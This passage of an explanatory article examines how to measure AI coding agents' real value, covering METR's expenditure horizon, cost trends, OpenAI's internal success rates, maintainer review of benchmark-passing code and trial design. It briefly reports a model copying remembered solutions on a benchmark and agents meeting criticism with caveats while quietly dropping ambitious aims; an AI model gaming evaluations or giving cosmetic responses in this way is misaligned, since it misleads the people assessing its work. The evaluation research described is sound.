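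Six AI models then started from record 78, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR reran each solution more than 40 times because training times vary by chance. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

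The horizons depend strongly on the estimate of human cost. METR recalculated them for the two best models under three assumptions. Dividing each horizon by the assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up also gives the agent's own speed-up at that level of spending, shown here in brackets:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
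| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.32%) | $2,300 (0.92%) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.44%) | $9,400 (0.94%) |

METR says the models' order is roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 is ahead in the first row and behind in the other two. The $14,400 figure is extrapolated from the curve, since it exceeds what METR spent. The speed-ups are more informative than the horizons here. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from the spending between $2,300 and $9,400, which was most of its budget.

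A team should stop well before the expenditure horizon, because the agent saves nothing there. With $160 spent, GPT-5.5 had achieved a speed-up that would have cost $400 in human work, a saving of $240. At $2,300 the saving was zero. METR suggests reporting the largest saving along the curve instead. That is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but METR finds it harder to estimate.

The trial also shows that counting accepted results is a fair comparison only when the results are worth about the same. The contest's maintainer judged three of Opus 4.8's five main changes fit to merge, and four of GPT-5.5's five. If each run used its full $10,000, an accepted change cost about $3,300 with Opus 4.8 and $2,500 with GPT-5.5. But the maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's 1.5% speed-up was usable, and half of GPT-5.5's 1%. Each 1% of usable speed-up therefore cost about $11,000 with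 Opus 4.8 and $20,000 with GPT-5.5, compared with $2,500 for people.

METR's scaffold was probably wasteful, since the agents had 32 GPUs constantly available and ran many needless experiments. METR expects a better scaffold to cut the cost substantially, but not to make the speed-ups much larger.

#### What the expenditure horizon leaves out

The measure covers agents working alone, while most programmers use them as assistants. A person who knows when to use the agent should do better than either would alone. But METR found in earlier research that AI assistance can make people's results worse, so the benefit is uncertain.

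The choice of problem matters too. Progress has to be fairly smooth and easy to verify, which rules out most software design. An agent will look worse if earlier agents have already found the easy improvements, and at least one record before number 78 came from an AI. Remembering later solutions from training will make an agent look better, so METR discarded a set of runs from a 2024 record after Opus 4.7 named later contributions and copied them.

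If a future agent beats people at every budget, the curves will never cross and the expenditure horizon won't exist. METR notes in its survey that comparing what agents and people each spend to reach a fixed score would still be useful.

The published values are also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the trial did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Even for the models METR did test, the dollar values are rough, because each model had only one run and the human costs are so uncertain. The method is more useful than the values, because a team with its own optimisation problem can plot the agent's progress against spending and stop when an engineer could make the next improvement for less.

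### Is the same work getting cheaper?

A cost comparison goes out of date when prices fall, and researchers disagree about how fast they fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates cost by multiplying the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the prices at the time, and it includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

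*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from 21,024 posted prices and an item-response estimate of each model's capability. At fixed capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The paper does not establish that the price per completed task fell, and its November version withdraws the August version's result on this.

| Estimate | What it measures | Annual fall in cost | Interval |
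|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) at a fixed score | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Competition mathematics (AIME) at a fixed score | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified at a fixed score | 4.7-fold | 1.5-fold rise to 32-fold fall |
| Zhu | Price per token at fixed capability | 1.7-fold | 1.1 to 2.4 |
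| Zhu | Price per task at fixed capability, March to July 2026 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold rise to 4.3-fold fall |

(The intervals are 90% for Gundlach and colleagues and 95% for Zhu.)

The two papers contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is strong for science and mathematics but weak for software, where they had 13 data points and could not rule out a rise in cost. Zhu's per-task series could not detect much of a change in either direction, because Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. Neither paper establishes that a fixed level of software work is getting cheaper per task.

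The papers also follow different models. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates track the best deals available, while Zhu's index averages over all models on sale. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the models in their data, the fall for SWE-bench Verified shrank to a factor of 1.6. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference, though, because even the lowest price per token for a model good enough to rank in the top quarter of Zhu's January 2025 models fell only 2.3-fold a year.

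Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the capability scale. Leaving out six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it reduced the estimated fall from 59% to 32% a year when capability was taken at its best estimate. An index can therefore rank models well but still be too unreliable to show how much more capability a dollar buys.

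Epoch AI estimates a much faster fall in cost, 13-fold a year. Zhu explains that Epoch's estimate covers the period since 2023 and uses the lowest cost of reaching each level of performance across models, effort settings and token budgets. Zhu had prices for only 14 of the 87 models that set these lowest costs, so Zhu couldn't test Epoch's claim. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that token prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

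Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running each benchmark's leading model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold at once. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a record score takes 100 times as many of them, the record costs 10 times as much.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that rising costs of this kind could make the time horizon misleading. If the cost of running agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they complete, the best agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen. Epoch AI replied that the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly, so high costs don't last. Redwood Research offers more direct evidence against Ord's concern. It put the cost of a task at a leading model's 50% horizon at about 3% of the human cost, or $72 for a 16-hour task at $150 an hour. That share has not risen as horizons have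 grown, and horizons doubled at a similar pace under all of Redwood's spending caps.

At such prices, a team that reviews code by hand would gain little by waiting for cheaper models. With $30 of checking, a fivefold drop in the price of model A's attempts, from $4 to $0.80, would cut the cost per accepted result by only 9%, from $56.67 to $51.33. Raising the success rate from 60% to 66% at the old price would save almost as much.

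## Checking the result against real software work

A model can lead on score and cost and still disappoint on a team's own work. Benchmark tasks have complete instructions and an automatic scorer, while everyday requests are often vague and a colleague decides whether the result is good enough. In 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how often agents complete their own researchers' requests, and METR asked open-source maintainers to judge code that had passed a benchmark's tests.

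### Success rates inside OpenAI

In November, OpenAI reported that agents were completing at least twice as large a share of its longer research tasks as in March. The figures count only tasks that an agent finished without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates depend on who decides whether a task succeeded. For its first report, in September, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes and excluded every task whose outcome was uncertain. If 30 of 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and 46% of the other 70 succeeded, or about 32 tasks, the success rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

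The September figures also counted successes where a person had stepped in, which happened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI updated its method for November, so the two reports don't form one continuous series.

OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise since March may not be due only to better models. Success rates vary widely between kinds of work. The table below lists the rates in OpenAI's summary, along with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

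| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

(Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories and may include some of the narrower ones.)

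Suppose a team gave agents one monitoring task for every four pieces of serving code in March, and equal numbers of each by October. At the rates above, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any change in the models. A change in the mix of tasks can also hide improvement. OpenAI found in September that staff were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, and if the tasks within each length band also became harder, the published rates understate the improvement. A team that tracks its own agents can remove much of this effect by calculating a success rate for each kind of work and averaging the rates with the same weights every month.

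The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 in October at public list prices, up from $1,500 in September and just over $600 in mid-August. At $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of an engineer's time. At the 90th percentile, daily use was worth $23,000. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says possible causes of the increase include more activity, more expensive models and changes to the scaffolds.

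The average daily running time of each researcher's agents rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) rightly cautions that running time is a poor measure of output quality. To work out the cost per accepted result, a company would also have to count the results its staff kept.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which was 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Comparing Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 46% therefore can't show whose models are better.

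### Do benchmarks overstate the horizon 33-fold?

Naam used the OpenAI and Google data to estimate 80% time horizons on real research tasks. He compared them with the horizons implied by ECI scores, where the horizon doubles every five index points. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Company | 80% horizon on real tasks | Ratio of index-based to real horizon | Implied index-based horizon |
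|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 | about 6 hours |
| OpenAI | about 16 minutes | 33 | about 9 hours |

The OpenAI figure already favors the models, because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He concludes that benchmark charts are badly misleading about what AI can do in real work, and that the gap between benchmark results and real work is growing.

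Part of the gap probably comes from whose working time each side counts. METR bases its task lengths on how long newcomers take, and on METR's own code newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular programmers. Naam accepts that experts' greater speed could explain a factor of up to 10. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a 16-minute task could take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between 1.8 and 6.6, and Google's 41-fold gap to between 2.3 and 8.2. But OpenAI says only that the lengths are estimates of how long a human would take, so the size of this correction is a guess.

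Missing context also makes the work harder for the agent. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. An agent that could pass a task in a benchmark might fail it in practice because nobody told it about a decision made last month. This limits how useful the agent is to a buyer, although better instructions could remove some of the problem.

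Messy requests and broken tools reduce the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon, because they cause failures on short tasks as well as long ones. METR measured a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If a tenth of all tasks, whatever their length, failed for reasons unrelated to a model with those horizons, it would have to pass 89% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, which it could do only up to a length of 2 hours. Its 80% horizon would halve, while its 50% horizon would fall by only a fifth, to 12.8 hours. If a fifth of all tasks failed this way, the model would have no 80% horizon.

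Selection affects both sides of the comparison. Benchmark builders prefer tasks that a program can score, which Naam thinks favours clear-cut problems over messy real work. Researchers also choose what to delegate and may do some quick, easy jobs themselves. Even without selection, time horizons normally differ widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) predicted that horizons across all economically valuable tasks would span several orders of magnitude. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software.

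The size of the gap also depends on the chosen success rate. A rough check is to fit METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two published length bands, placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

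The October 80% horizon matches Naam's figure partly by luck, since his includes adjustments this calculation leaves out. If the index-based 50% horizon is four times the 80% one, as it was for Mythos Preview, it comes to about 35 hours. That is 16 times the real 50% horizon, half the gap Naam found at 80%. The difference between newcomers' and experts' working times could explain most or all of this smaller gap.

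The growth rates differ even more. At 80% success, progress inside OpenAI looks far slower than on METR's chart, as Naam says. At 50%, the horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's four. If both months' curves are given the same slope, the approach that predicted unseen results better on METR's data, the horizon doubles about every three and a half months at either success rate. All these estimates rest on four rounded percentages, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest task in either band. Naam's calculation covers June to October and may be more accurate at the short end. But a trend that depends this much on the fitted curve is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

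Naam is right that nobody should expect 80% success on a nine-hour job just because an index predicts it. The ratio of 33 combines the models' failures with differences in timing, requests and tools, so it doesn't show that the models are 33 times less capable than the benchmarks indicate. It also doesn't help in choosing between two models, unless messy work lowers one model's performance more than the other's.

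### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In software, a more direct check is to ask a project's maintainers whether they would accept the agent's code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging means accepting it. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews as high quality.

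The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to fix the original problem. METR had already suggested in its August 2025 *Research Update* that automatic scoring may overstate how well agents do real work, partly because it ignores formatting and general code quality.

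METR also checked how strict the maintainers were by mixing known-good human changes into the reviews without saying which were which, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so a rejected AI change isn't necessarily bad. METR corrects for this by dividing the AI's approval rate by the human one. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, for example, the corrected rate would be 34 / 68, or 50%.

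daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* summarises the result as an average gap of 24 percentage points between the test scores and the maintainers' approval rates. It adds that approval may be improving more slowly than test scores, but this finding is weaker.

When comparing models, the variation in how often maintainers reject passing code matters more than the average rejection rate. LeadDev reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the changes that pass the tests, depending on the model. Suppose model A passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers reject two-thirds of those changes, while model B passes on 70% and they reject half. Model A scores 10 points higher on the benchmark, but it produces acceptable code on only about 27% of tasks, compared with 35% for model B.

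The study covers small fixes to three mature Python projects and predates most of the models a team would now consider, so its percentages may not hold for newer models or other kinds of code. The review method would still work for them. OpenAI's staff report similar problems in their own work, and TechRadar writes that seemingly finished tasks can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

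### Why output counts can mislead

Companies can more easily count what developers produce, but those counts also depend on how people use the agents and how the company organises work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026).

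The two increases are compatible, because writing code is only part of making a release. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while design, review and testing take as long as before. Work per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or 77% of what it was, so the same team can make 30% more releases. A better coding model would then add little, because even one that wrote code instantly could raise releases by only 56% over the level without AI.

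OpenAI's data have the same weakness. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI acknowledges that such counts are easy to collect but hard to connect to research progress. Its own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI measures, although the two indexes use different tests.

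A before-and-after count is a poor way to compare two models. If a team switches from model A to model B and merges 20% more changes the next month, the cause could be B, easier tasks that month, staff getting better at using agents, or people splitting their work into smaller changes. Randomly assigning the models to similar tasks over the same period makes most of these explanations unlikely. A controlled trial rules out more of them by giving both models the same tasks.

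### Running a trial on your own tasks

The tasks should come from recent work that has never been public, so that neither model could have trained on the solutions. The best source is a random sample of the past few months' requests, with each kind of task in the same proportion as in the work the team plans to delegate. Hand-picking requests that the current model failed would favour its rival. If the team already uses one of the models, that model may have written some of the accepted solutions, and the tests may fit its style. Using changes that people made without an agent avoids this problem.

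Each model then gets the original request and the code as it stood before the work began, under the equal conditions described earlier. Tidying up the requests would make the trial easier than the real job. If staff normally answer an agent's questions, the team should write answers in advance and give both models the same ones.

Reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote which change. Someone else has to remove model names, automatic summaries and other identifying marks, then present the changes in random order. The same person should review both models' changes for a given task, so that a strict reviewer affects both equally. Including some human-written changes, as in METR's study, shows how often reviewers reject good work. At the end, the reviewers can guess which model wrote each change. If they are right much more than half the time, they were able to recognise the models and may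 have favoured one.

The team should write down the pass rule before anyone sees a result. One reasonable rule is that a change passes if the existing tests succeed and the reviewer would merge it after at most ten minutes of corrections. The rule should also state how to score refusals, timeouts and cheating. The team should also fix the number of tasks in advance, because stopping as soon as one model pulls ahead makes them more likely to mistake a chance lead for a real one.

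#### How many tasks a 10-point difference takes

Let d be the true difference between the models' success rates, and s the share of tasks that one model passes and the other fails. As in the Terminal-Bench example, the standard error of the measured lead on n tasks is √((s − d²) / n). A lead has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as real at the usual 95% level. If the true difference is 2.8 standard errors, the measured lead will exceed that threshold about 80% of the time. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

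n = 7.84 × (s − d²) / d²

Suppose only A passes 15% of the tasks and only B passes 5%. Then d is 0.10, s is 0.20, and

n = 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.01) / 0.01 ≈ 149

The required number rises quickly if the models disagree more often or the difference is smaller:

| Share of tasks on which the models disagree | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 15-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 619 tasks | 149 tasks | 62 tasks |
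| 30% | 933 tasks | 227 tasks | 97 tasks |
| 50% | 1,560 tasks | 384 tasks | 166 tasks |

The last row shows roughly what a team would need if the two models' successes were unrelated. A pilot of about 30 tasks gives a rough estimate of the disagreement rate. The team should count the disagreements without looking at which model won, so an early lead doesn't influence the design.

Reviewers' mistakes increase the number of tasks needed. If a tenth of all verdicts are wrong at random, a true 10-point difference appears as 8 points on average. The models' results also appear to differ on 31% of tasks instead of 20%, and the required number of tasks rises from 149 to about 370. With two reviewers per change and a third to settle disagreements, about 200 tasks would be enough, provided that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. But that takes around 860 reviews, compared with 740 for 370 tasks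 with one reviewer per change. A team with plenty of old requests should therefore use more tasks instead of more reviewers.

Reviewing is the main expense. Checking two models' attempts at 149 tasks costs about $8,900 at $30 per review. Running the models adds about $750, at $4 per attempt for one and $1 for the other. If each failed task takes $300 of an engineer's time to finish and the models cost the same to run, a 10-point higher success rate saves $30 per task, so the trial pays for itself after about 320 tasks. Reviewers can lower the cost by skipping any change that fails the existing tests, since it fails the pass rule anyway.

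A small team may have only 50 suitable tasks. If the results differ on 20% of them, the team can reliably detect a difference of about 16 or 17 percentage points, but not one as small as 10.

#### Projects that take days

Few teams have 150 longer projects, so these need a different kind of trial. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", in which agents try to answer the same question as a finished but unpublished study. The researchers gave agents the questions from two AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars for model use and computing. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' two results and rejected both.

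The researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They also responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A team could use such logs to decide where a person should step in.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Hiding the model names would make a comparison between two models fairer, but the reviewers could still favour the model whose method was closer to theirs. Two projects are also far too few to rank models of similar ability.
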